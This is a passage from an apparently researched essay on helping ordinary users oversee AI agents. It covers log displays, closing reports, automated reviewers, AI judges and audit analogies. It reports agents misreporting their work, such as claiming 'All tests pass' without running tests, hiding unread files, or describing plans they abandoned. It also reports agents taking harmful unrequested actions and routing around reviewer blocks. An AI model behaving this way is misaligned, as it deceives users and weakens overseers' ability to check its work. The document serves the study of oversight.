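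Twenty people who used agents at least weekly each reviewed two or three office tasks. In some sessions they had only a chat window showing the request, a list of completed steps and the results. In others they also had the diagram. Their judgment of whether the agent had completed the task was correct in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram (30%) and 15 of 23 with it (65%).

Every task contained an error, and the benefit depended on what kind:

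| Task | Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort news articles | The request swapped the destinations of the relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Organise a list of books | The request left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet | The agent read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
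| Screen CVs for a job in Europe | The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram was most useful when the error changed the diagram's shape. In the news task, the arrows led from each group of articles to the wrong destination. In the book task, the arrows led to two sheets instead of three, and one participant said, "There should be a third branch."

The error with the customer reviews also affected the shape of the diagram, since no arrow led from the existing reviews to the step that should have filtered them. Most people overlooked the missing arrow, perhaps because counting the sheets was easier than working out which steps should depend on each other.

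The CV task most resembles the Lisbon booking. The steps and arrows were all correct, and people had to doubt one place name in one document to find the error. The diagram helped only one more person out of six find it. A diagram of the Lisbon booking would have the same steps and arrows whether the agent had booked the flexible rate or the Saver rate.

Wu and colleagues also went through the screen recordings to see how people had reached their judgements:

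| What participants checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 0 of 3 |
| The results only | 1 of 10 |
| The diagram only | 0 of 2 |
| The results and the diagram, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Several sources against each other | 17 of 23 |

Participants who looked only at the results often just checked that some output existed. One saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, assumed the agent had done its job, and compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

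Comparing sources could mean checking the request against the spreadsheet, or rerunning a step to see whether it gave the same result. This worked in 11 of 13 sessions with the diagram and often worked without it too, in 6 of 10 sessions, for an overall success rate of 74%. But participants chose how to review, and those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with, so telling everyone to compare sources would probably not raise the success rate to 74%.

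### Why the two teams reached different results

The flowchart was the worst of the three designs that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried, and people using their combined display caught no more errors than people using Magentic-UI's ordinary one. In the Trace2Flow trial, however, a diagram doubled the number of correct judgements. Much of the difference is probably due to how much the ordinary displays already showed. The chat window in the Trace2Flow trial showed little of how information had moved between steps, so the diagram gave people new evidence. Magentic-UI's ordinary display already contained every action and screenshot, so the new design mostly reorganised them.

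The errors also differed. In two of the four Trace2Flow tasks, results had gone to the wrong place or missed one destination, and a diagram shows such errors well. Magentic-UI's tasks were factual questions, and the agent could take all the expected steps but still read or choose the wrong detail. The small benefit in the CV task suggests that Trace2Flow would have helped much less with errors of that kind.

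The Trace2Flow trial may also have exaggerated the benefit because Wu and colleagues selected only tasks with errors. As in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, people could score well just by being suspicious. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues included correct answers, so they could distinguish people who were skilled from those who were only suspicious.

Suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because 70% of the people who found the errors in the news and book tasks mentioned the diagram when explaining how they noticed them. A diagram probably helps people find missing or misdirected steps, but there is little reason to expect it to help them find a wrong detail inside a step that looks normal.

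### Showing only the steps that matter

Another approach is to leave out most of the log. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first measured how much of it a reader needs. Two researchers went through 96 web tasks and marked each step needed to trace or check the answer. On average, only 3 of 12 steps were needed. The rest were mostly failed attempts, searches the agent later abandoned, and actions such as loading pages and scrolling.

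The tool, also called HANSEL, uses an AI model to select the web pages that support the agent's answer. It highlights the relevant parts and reopens the pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place. If a user asks for the cheapest apartment in Detroit and the agent searches in Highland Park instead, the user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

Fourteen people each did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with the agent's answer and ordinary links to its sources. The full list of steps was available in both cases. Participants had to submit the right answer, which is harder than noticing that the agent's answer is wrong. When the agent was wrong, they succeeded in 17 of 28 cases (61%) with the ordinary display and 19 of 28 (68%) with HANSEL. Across all tasks, accuracy rose from 75% to 82% with HANSEL, a difference too small to distinguish from chance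 in a trial of this size.

The saving in effort was clearer. For tasks that participants got right, the average time fell from 168 seconds with the ordinary display to 130 seconds with HANSEL. Participants using the ordinary display often repeated the agent's searches in their own browser, one filter at a time. With HANSEL, they reached half of their correct answers without leaving the tool.

This convenience makes the reader depend on HANSEL's selection. In a technical test, HANSEL found 86% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. If the error is on a page HANSEL leaves out, the reader will see it only by opening the full list of steps or searching independently.

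Confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, far more than accuracy did. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants confirm that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept its answer without checking whether those actions were correct. People made much the same mistake with the flowchart.

HANSEL may be better at revealing answers with no evidence behind them. In one of the 96 tasks, an agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia answered from general knowledge instead of from a page it had visited. A reader could easily miss this in a long log but would probably notice if HANSEL displayed no evidence pages. The researchers suggest this use but did not test it with participants.

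### Finding risks and answering questions about a log

After their interviews about OpenClaw, Peng and Li tested a prototype called AgentTrace, which has a separate view for each of the five things they thought a user should be able to reconstruct. Twelve people reviewed three invented tasks in which the agent had also done something risky, such as changing a system settings file or leaving a program running in the background. They saw each task both in AgentTrace and as a chat-style summary with a simplified log.

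On average, participants found 3.8 of 5 risky actions with AgentTrace and 2.1 with the summary and log. They correctly answered 85% of factual questions about the agent's work with AgentTrace, compared with 61% without it. Their plans for cleaning up scored an average of 3.4 out of 4, compared with 1.6. People using AgentTrace more often named the files, settings and programs they would need to deal with, while those using the summary tended to make vague suggestions such as uninstalling the agent.

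Confidence in judging whether the agent had behaved safely rose from 3.1 to 5.4 out of 7, this time alongside a large improvement in detection. But the test suited AgentTrace, because Peng and Li had designed it to list lasting changes to a computer, and several of the planted risks were such changes. They also did not report how often participants flagged harmless actions. The result is good evidence that a list of lasting changes helps people find those changes, which a closing report may omit. It provides little evidence about errors like the Saver rate.

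Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores in *From Watching to Steering*. Their tool, VibeTrace, shows a coding agent's work as a branching tree instead of a long text log. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about real coding sessions, half with each display. They answered 95% correctly with the tree, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the text.

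Some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was an error to find. VibeTrace also marks failed steps in red, but no step failed in the Lisbon log. The tree should therefore be most useful to someone who already knows a task went wrong, such as a developer investigating a complaint. In a separate study by Yan and colleagues, eight experienced users typically used the tree to answer specific questions rather than to reconstruct the whole history.

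The five tools compare as follows:

| Trial | Earlier display | Measure | Earlier display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Full trace with screenshots | Wrong answers recognised | 54% | 54% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Full list of steps and source links | Wrong answers corrected | 61% | 68% |
| Wu and colleagues | List of completed steps and results | Faulty tasks recognised | 30% | 65% |
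| Peng and Li | Summary and simplified log | Risky actions found | 42% | 76% |
| Yan and colleagues | Full text log | Questions answered correctly | 76% | 95% |

Gains were smallest in the two trials where people already had the full record and had to find the error themselves. Gains were larger where the earlier display left out useful information or where a question directed people to the relevant part. The table can't be used to rank the tools, because the measures differ and all five trials were small. But in the four trials that tested whether people could find errors without a specific question, people using the new displays still missed about a quarter to a half of the errors, even though the researchers had asked them to check.

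### Telling users what the agent assumed

Participants in the Magentic-UI studies particularly liked the list of assumptions. For the aquarium, the list could include the assumption that the family did not live in Washington State. For Lisbon, it could include the assumption that a non-refundable room was acceptable once the flexible rate had sold out, so a traveller could understand the error without knowing what a Saver rate was.

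However, the list has to be complete to be useful, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand. A commercial product would need software to write it, probably another AI model, which might leave out an important assumption. Two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions, but most users would have no way of knowing whether a short list was complete. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent did not mention to the user and point to the evidence for them.

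An agent can also ask about an assumption before acting on it. People in the opening Magentic-UI study welcomed such questions, especially if the agent asked several at once. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with manipulative websites, one participant wanted the agent to pause whenever it had to choose a product. Questions about every small choice would soon tire people, so designers have to decide which assumptions the agent should ask about and which it should only record in the log. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the broader problem of how to involve people in an agent's work.

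### Simpler notices for people who were not asked to read

Research on privacy policies suggests how much the instruction to review may matter. *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley, Cesca and colleagues, 2010) tested a "nutrition label" for privacy, a standard table showing what data a company collects and how it uses them. In an online study of 764 people, those given the table or one of two shorter standard formats found information more accurately and quickly than those given ordinary policies. The participants had questions to answer, as in the VibeTrace trial.

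*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested simpler privacy notices on people who were asked for sensitive personal information. The simpler versions had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, what rights they expected to have, or how willing they were to share the information.

The two results are compatible, because a clear layout helps someone who is looking for an answer but does much less for someone who sees the notice while trying to do something else. The studies also used different notices and measures, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a person whose agent has just reported that a hotel is booked is probably more like Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants than Kelley's.

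Some people who tested the new displays expected to be less careful outside the study. One participant in the last Magentic-UI study thought there were too many requirements to check them all, but was still glad to have them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have checked more than usual because they knew a researcher was watching and had asked for correct answers.

Designers may help users catch more errors by persuading more of them to open their logs than by improving the display. Suppose 100 users each have a log with a harmful error, ten of them open it, and readers notice 54% of the errors. Users then catch about five errors. With a display that raised the detection rate to 68%, they would catch about seven. If ten more people opened their logs and read them as carefully as the first ten, users would catch about eleven with the original display.

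## Handing the reading to the agent, to software or to professionals

Most people will probably leave most logs unopened, and even those who tested the best new displays missed many errors. They could delegate the reading. The agent already summarises its work in a closing report, some companies now use AI models as reviewers, and governments have long paid professional auditors to check other people's records.

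### How much of the work a closing report covers

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing reports with their logs, using 5,851 coding sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset. They split each report into separate claims and looked for the action in the log that each claim referred to. Their main measure, omission, is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

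omission = 1 − (actions the report refers to / all actions in the log)

The Lisbon log has nine actions. The closing report mentioned the flights, the hotel and the forwarded confirmations, which match the two payments and the email, so omission is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. If the agent had also reported the switch to the Saver rate, omission would have fallen to 0.56. Reporting that it had read the calendar would have lowered omission by the same amount, because the measure counts missing actions without weighing their importance.

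In the coding sessions, the reports referred to an average of only 9.4% of actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 4 of the 59, which explains much of the low average. A claim such as "updated all the tests" counts as one action even if the agent edited ten files, so the 9.4% probably understates how much a reader learns.

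The researchers also gave an AI model each report on its own and asked it to list the kinds of action in the log, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of real actions that were listed. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. F1 also penalises brevity, so a model that correctly lists five of a log's 50 actions, with no errors, scores 0.18.

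Thin reports are normal, whether the work is good or bad. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so users can't judge when to open the log by how thin the report is.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often depart from their plans, dropping 28% of the planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether an agent's final report then describes the plan or what the agent did. They calculated the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log.

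Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports doing all three, the whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log. Subtracting the log match from the plan match gives 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, and a positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

The median across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison uses only six broad types of action, so it cannot prove that any particular report was false. But it suggests that closing reports are least informative about changes of plan, such as the Lisbon agent's switch of rate.

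### "All tests pass"

Some reports were wrong. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run, only text searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log ended with a command that only checks which files have changed.

Other studies suggest that such reports are common when a task involves a lot of reading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

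The results were better on small coding tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent set-ups on tasks with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs each, most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Agents may do worse on long tasks because there is more to skip.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked agents to build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. With so few cases, the true error rate for admissions could still be as high as about 13%, but a user can reasonably accept an admission of failure and check a claim of completion more carefully.

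Even a true report of passing tests may be weak evidence. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed hidden tests written by the researchers, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, the figure was 24.5%. A user who confirmed in the log that the tests had run would have learned very little about whether the software worked.

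### Sessions with and without an automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can read the log itself or check each action before it runs, so it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Among the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

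An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity score of at least 7, but the gap appeared at every severity cut-off Anthropic tried.

The comparison depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automated ones, each group contains 63 seriously harmful sessions, and the systems flag all of these. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 automated ones, the published rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. These totals are hypothetical because Anthropic does not give the real ones. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

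The grader may also bias the results. If it misses the same kinds of harm as the reviewer, automated review will look safer than it is. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, warns that AI graders sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models. A sample graded by people who did not know which mode each session had used would be much stronger evidence.

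### What the reviewer's error rates mean

The reviewer's miss rate varies greatly with the test. Anthropic reported in March that the reviewer missed 17% of real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, but there were only 52 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research test the reviewer on artificial attacks, and improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. A stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks found a miss rate of 81%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

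Even an imperfect reviewer can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. With a miss rate of 17% and Anthropic's reported false alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer blocks 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones. Someone who checked only the blocked actions would read about 483 lines, roughly one in six of them harmful. This higher proportion should also make the harmful actions easier to notice, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. The other 17 harmful actions would go ahead without anyone looking at them.

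Users see few of the blocked actions because Claude usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so the user takes over when the work is already going badly, perhaps after hours of not following it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How often AI judges agree with people

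Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich originally planned to measure how many claims in closing reports were false, using an AI model as the judge. They checked its verdicts by hand on 99 claims that simple matching rules had been unable to settle:

| | Model: log supports claim | Model: log does not support claim |
|---|---|---|
| Person: log supports claim | 29 | 7 |
| Person: log does not support claim | 37 | 26 |

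The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the person 36%, so two unrelated judges with those habits would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges achieved:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model's errors were also mostly on the lenient side. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Their omission figure still holds, because a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete than they are.

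AI judges have done much better elsewhere. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, a judge agreed with people on 89% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.77 and no strong tendency to be lenient. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Both judges worked from written criteria for each task, whereas the judge of closing reports had no such criteria for what counted as support for a loosely worded claim. That probably explains much of the difference, although the claims were also unusually hard.

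A high rate of agreement can mislead when failures are rare. One judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) agreed with a person in 77% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.142. The person had passed 90 of the 100 cases, so a judge that passed everything would have reached 90% agreement without finding any failures. A company that advertises how often its reviewer agrees with people should also publish the share of failures the reviewer catches.

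### What automated log analysis found

The strongest evidence that software can find errors like the one in Lisbon comes from research on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They had an AI model search the logs of 2,184 of these runs for behaviour they had described in advance, such as making the correct type of booking with the wrong details.

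In a simulation of airline customer service, one agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another moved all of a customer's flights to business class despite a request to keep the return in economy. An ordinary benchmark score would count these costly mistakes as failures, the same as a harmless refusal to answer.

The search also exposed a fault in the benchmark. An agent included in the benchmark's official code had been receiving examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results. They say they would never have found the problem from the final scores alone.

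Dubois and colleagues checked 116 of the model's findings by hand, and between 87% and 100% were correct, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many errors the model had missed, because that would have meant reading long logs in which it had found nothing. A tool that finds only ten errors out of 100 but raises no false alarms would score 100% on their check. They therefore advise researchers to read a sample of the logs in which the model flagged nothing too, and to repeat the whole check whenever they change the model.

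The airline search worked partly because the model could compare each booking with the customer's instructions. A reviewer that saw the Lisbon log without the request would have no reason to object to the Saver rate.

### Government auditors and villagers in Indonesia

Professional auditors are expensive, but they may not need to read everything if people expect them to look. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) tested this in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told before construction that an audit was certain.

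Olken's engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the amount of rock, sand and gravel used. They also surveyed local prices and wages to estimate what each road cost, then compared that with what the village said it had spent. The gap, Olken's measure of missing money, averaged 27.7% in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2% in villages with it.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, and seldom proved theft. That may be why so much money still disappeared even when an audit was certain.

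People also adapted to what the auditors checked. The auditors did not examine who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages. Olken regards the hiring as a possible substitute for stealing, though officials may have hired relatives because they expected good work from them.

Olken also tested whether the villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages, the researchers distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. On average, missing spending fell by at most three percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing materials did not fall. Villagers who had worked on the road could recover their own wages, whereas everyone shared the benefit of an extra truckload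 of gravel. Ignorance does not explain the difference, because villagers seemed, if anything, better informed about the materials than about the wages.

By the same logic, users should be more willing to check an agent's charges to their own card than its use of an employer's money. An audit could give an agent's developer a reason to fix errors before an auditor finds them, even though it cannot frighten the agent as it might an official. The developer might then focus on whatever the auditor measures.

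Auditors may also discourage other people from checking. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's data and found that the invitations and comment forms substantially reduced missing spending in villages with no guaranteed audit, but had no effect where an audit was coming. If users react to an automated reviewer in the same way, they will check less themselves. Relying on the reviewer instead would be better for dangerous commands, of which it caught 89% and people caught 13.6%, but worse for mistakes it was not built to find.

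### Auditors chosen by the factories they inspect

An auditor's independence can matter as much as their skill. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure the factories' emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these factories over two years.

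Independent engineers checked the auditors' honesty by measuring the same pollutants at the same places soon afterwards. Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, they reported 73% of factories as just below the limit and 7% as over it, while the engineers found 19% just below and 59% over.

Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost. An auditor who insisted on measuring would have been more expensive and less welcome to the factories.

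For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, had engineers recheck 20% of their readings, and in the second year paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The evaluation organisation 3ie reports that the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

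Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new scheme. This makes it unlikely that the scheme had merely attracted more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. They expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, they expected higher pay to do little if nobody rechecked the readings.

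### Who should choose and pay an agent's reviewer

Anthropic supplies the agent, the automated reviewer and most of the published evidence that the reviewer works, and it hired the outside companies that tested the reviewer. There is no sign that any of them misreported their results, and Apollo Research kept some of its attacks hidden from Anthropic, which makes Apollo's test more credible. But a developer that chooses its own reviewer has some of the same conflicts of interest as a factory that chooses its own auditor.

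The developer has reasons to want a good reviewer, since an agent that deletes a customer's database causes a complaint and bad publicity. But every block slows the product down, and a customer is more likely to notice an interruption than to notice that the agent booked a non-refundable room for a trip that goes ahead. Commercial pressure should therefore produce reviewers that are better at preventing visible disasters than mistakes customers tend to miss.

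Letting users choose the reviewer would put the decision with the people who bear the loss. But users would find it hard to judge a reviewer's quality, since they rarely learn what it has missed. They might choose the reviewer that interrupts them least, as many Claude Code users turned off permission prompts.

The Gujarat scheme suggests a better arrangement, in which a regulator or insurer assigns the reviewer, pays it from a common fund, and has someone else recheck a random share of its decisions, including decisions to allow an action. Large employers could do something similar by letting a department that does not benefit from the agent's speed choose the reviewer. But rechecking takes skilled time and lets strangers see what people asked their agents to do. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement on agents, whose errors are harder to define than a false pollution reading.

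An auditor who reads a sample of logs cannot replace a reviewer that sees every action. The auditor might discover that an agent often books non-refundable rooms and get the developer to fix it, but the traveller in Lisbon would recover the £171 only if the sample included their log and the auditor read it before the hotel's deadline.

### Judgements that only the user can make

A reviewer with the traveller's original request could have caught the Saver rate, because free cancellation was a stated condition. Deciding what to do next is harder. One traveller would pay more for a flexible room elsewhere, another would accept the Saver rate because the trip is certain, and a third would give up the trip. A hotel expert could explain the options but could not know which one the traveller wanted.

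Reasonable people also disagree about whether a result is good enough, as users in the Magentic-UI studies did over the aquarium prices. Dubois and colleagues recommend combining several human raters' answers to subjective questions. That works for judging whether a chatbot is polite, but raters can't determine by majority vote whether this traveller minds losing £171.

Users can delegate more if they write down their preferences beforehand, since AI judges do much better with written criteria. But nobody can list every preference in advance. The traveller, for example, may not have thought about cancellation terms until the flexible rate sold out. A reviewer can check the agent's work against the written preferences and point out choices they don't cover, but the user still has to make those choices, preferably before the agent pays.

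## A log design that ordinary users could use

Nobody appears to have tested a complete log design on people who use an agent at home, so any proposal has to combine parts that have better evidence behind them with parts that have less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points out that most earlier research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or measures how people do artificial checking tasks. Researchers therefore know more about what helps someone who is already checking than about what gets people to check every week.

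### A short page in front of the full log

The software should still record every action, because someone may need the whole record months later for a dispute or an investigation. But the user should get a short review page, with the full log one click away. If an agent takes 300 actions a week, reading the full log at five seconds a line would take 25 minutes, and most of the lines would be about searches and page loads.

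The page should start with what the agent spent, sent, deleted or shared. This part has some experimental support, since Peng and Li's participants found more risky actions with a prototype that listed lasting changes.

The log should then list the assumptions the agent made. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* praised such a list, and two of them used it to find errors, but the study did not measure its effect separately. Some participants wanted to change an assumption they disagreed with and have the agent redo the work, so the log should let users correct each one.

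The page should also list what the agent did not find or do. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". The researchers' final display therefore used different marks for requirements that the agent had met, had contradicted or could not confirm. Such a list might help people catch more errors at home, but this is only an inference.

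Software should build all of this from the log, because agents' closing reports omit most actions. Each claim of success should link to the action that verified it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* shows why these links are hard to add afterwards. Simple rules could search the log for any file or command that a claim named, but they settled only 45% of the verdicts, and most of the rest went to an AI model that proved too lenient. It would be safer to make the agent attach a log entry number to each claim, and to label any claim without one "not verified". Rules can also check some claims that the agent did not do something. If it reports that it did not change a file, the log should contain no changes to that file.

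A link proves only that an action took place, and the reader still has to judge whether that action supports the claim. People who reviewed answers with linked citations recognised barely half of the wrong ones. The main benefit of links may be that a missing one is easy to see, but nobody has tested this on ordinary users.

### Stopping errors before they become permanent

Some errors need attention before the user reads the log, so users should be able to set rules in advance for when the agent must ask them first. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. It also suggests matching the response to the risk, so that minor alerts are left for a scheduled review and serious ones halt the agent. The best evidence for such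 rules is the State Department's alert for unusual access to email, but that is a single success, and it involved professional analysts rather than ordinary users.

A standing permission should not cover new risks. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent asks for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks more dangerous. By the same principle, a user who lets an agent order groceries has not agreed to a £300 order from the same shop.

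Users push back on plans far more often than on permission prompts, so the planning stage is a good time to ask them questions. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch an error in a detail that the agent fills in later. In the Lisbon plan, the agent should therefore have asked whether to book a non-refundable room, try another hotel or ask again if the flexible rate had sold out. This suggestion goes beyond the evidence on plans, because the usage data do not show whether people answer such questions carefully.

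When an action does go ahead, a delay or an undo period gives the user time to notice a mistake. The case for this rests on the break-even rule rather than on a trial. But an undo button may promise more than it can deliver. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies actions before they run, according to whether software can restore the earlier state exactly, can only compensate for the change, can recover with difficulty, or cannot reverse the effect at all. To justify a promise of restoration, the software needs:

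- a copy of the relevant earlier state
- the authority to restore it
- a recovery method that someone has verified
- protection for any work done since
- a clear boundary that excludes permanent effects outside the system.

Undoing an agent's action by restoring an earlier copy can erase work the user did later. For example, if the agent deletes some contacts from an address book on Monday and the user adds others on Tuesday, restoring the copy from before the deletion would erase the new ones.

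*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an undo button beside each reversible action in the log. If an action can't be undone, like sending an email, the interface should make that clear and offer the best alternative, such as a follow-up message. Holding each email for ten minutes before sending it is simpler.

Delaying only the irreversible actions need not slow an agent much. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. At that rate, an agent that took 300 actions a week would be delayed about once a week. An agent that handles email would be delayed more often.

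Providers should also test the agent's ability to recover, because an agent that shops well may still be bad at undoing a purchase. *UndoBench* (2026) measures the two abilities separately in 36 workflows, some of which involve messages or payments. Its main study creates a fault after an action has taken effect but before the agent receives confirmation, when an agent that tried again could pay twice.

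If the user doesn't answer an alert, the safest default is for the agent not to act. IMDA recommends denying an action when the people who should approve it are unreachable. A shopper might miss a bargain, but would not end up with an unwanted purchase.

An automated reviewer should read everything the user will not. It needs the original request and the user's rules as well as the log. The choice of reviewer also matters. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as supervisors on 87 agent runs and scored them on the damage they prevented, minus a penalty for interruptions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 29.1 points and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, scored 27.5. The other three were at least six points behind, though most differences between pairs of models could have been due to chance. The two leaders did the most reasoning at each checkpoint, so a small model may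 be good enough if it can reason at length. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway.

### Five minutes a week

Consider an invented user whose agent handles email and small purchases. In one week the agent works on about 40 errands and takes 300 actions. It reads or searches 205 times, and it labels, archives or drafts messages 54 times. It also sends 26 emails, makes six purchases, deletes five newsletters, shares two files and changes two settings. The user is willing to spend five minutes a week on oversight:

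| What the user sees | Entries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts during the week | 3 | 30 s |
| Spent: each purchase, with price and return deadline | 6 | 30 s |
| Sent: four emails to new recipients, and one line for the other 22 | 5 | 25 s |
| Deleted, shared or changed: one line for the newsletters, two files, two settings | 5 | 25 s |
| Assumptions | 5 | 50 s |
| Not found or not done | 3 | 30 s |
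| One errand chosen at random, with the original request | 8 log lines | 60 s |
| Time left to follow links and correct mistakes | – | 50 s |

Fourteen actions each have their own line, 27 are grouped into two lines, and the other 259 appear only in the log. The times are based on five seconds for a plain fact and ten for an alert or anything that needs judgement.

The user has told the agent to ask before it spends more than £50, buys anything the shop won't take back, sends an attachment to a new recipient or deletes anything permanently. Two of this week's three alerts come from these rules. The user turns down a £64 pair of running shoes in a final sale and approves an email sending a tenancy agreement to a letting agent. The third alert is a false alarm from the automated reviewer. Anthropic reported a false alarm rate of 0.4% for its own reviewer, and at that rate a user should expect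 about one a week.

One of the six purchases on the page is printer ink for £18, which looks like a normal price. Under "assumptions", the user reads that the usual brand was out of stock and that the agent assumed another brand would do. The user knows that the printer rejects other brands and sends the ink back. Further down, the page lists a refund from a train company as "requested, not confirmed", because the agent's claim links to a submitted form but the log contains no reply. A closing report might have described the refund as settled.

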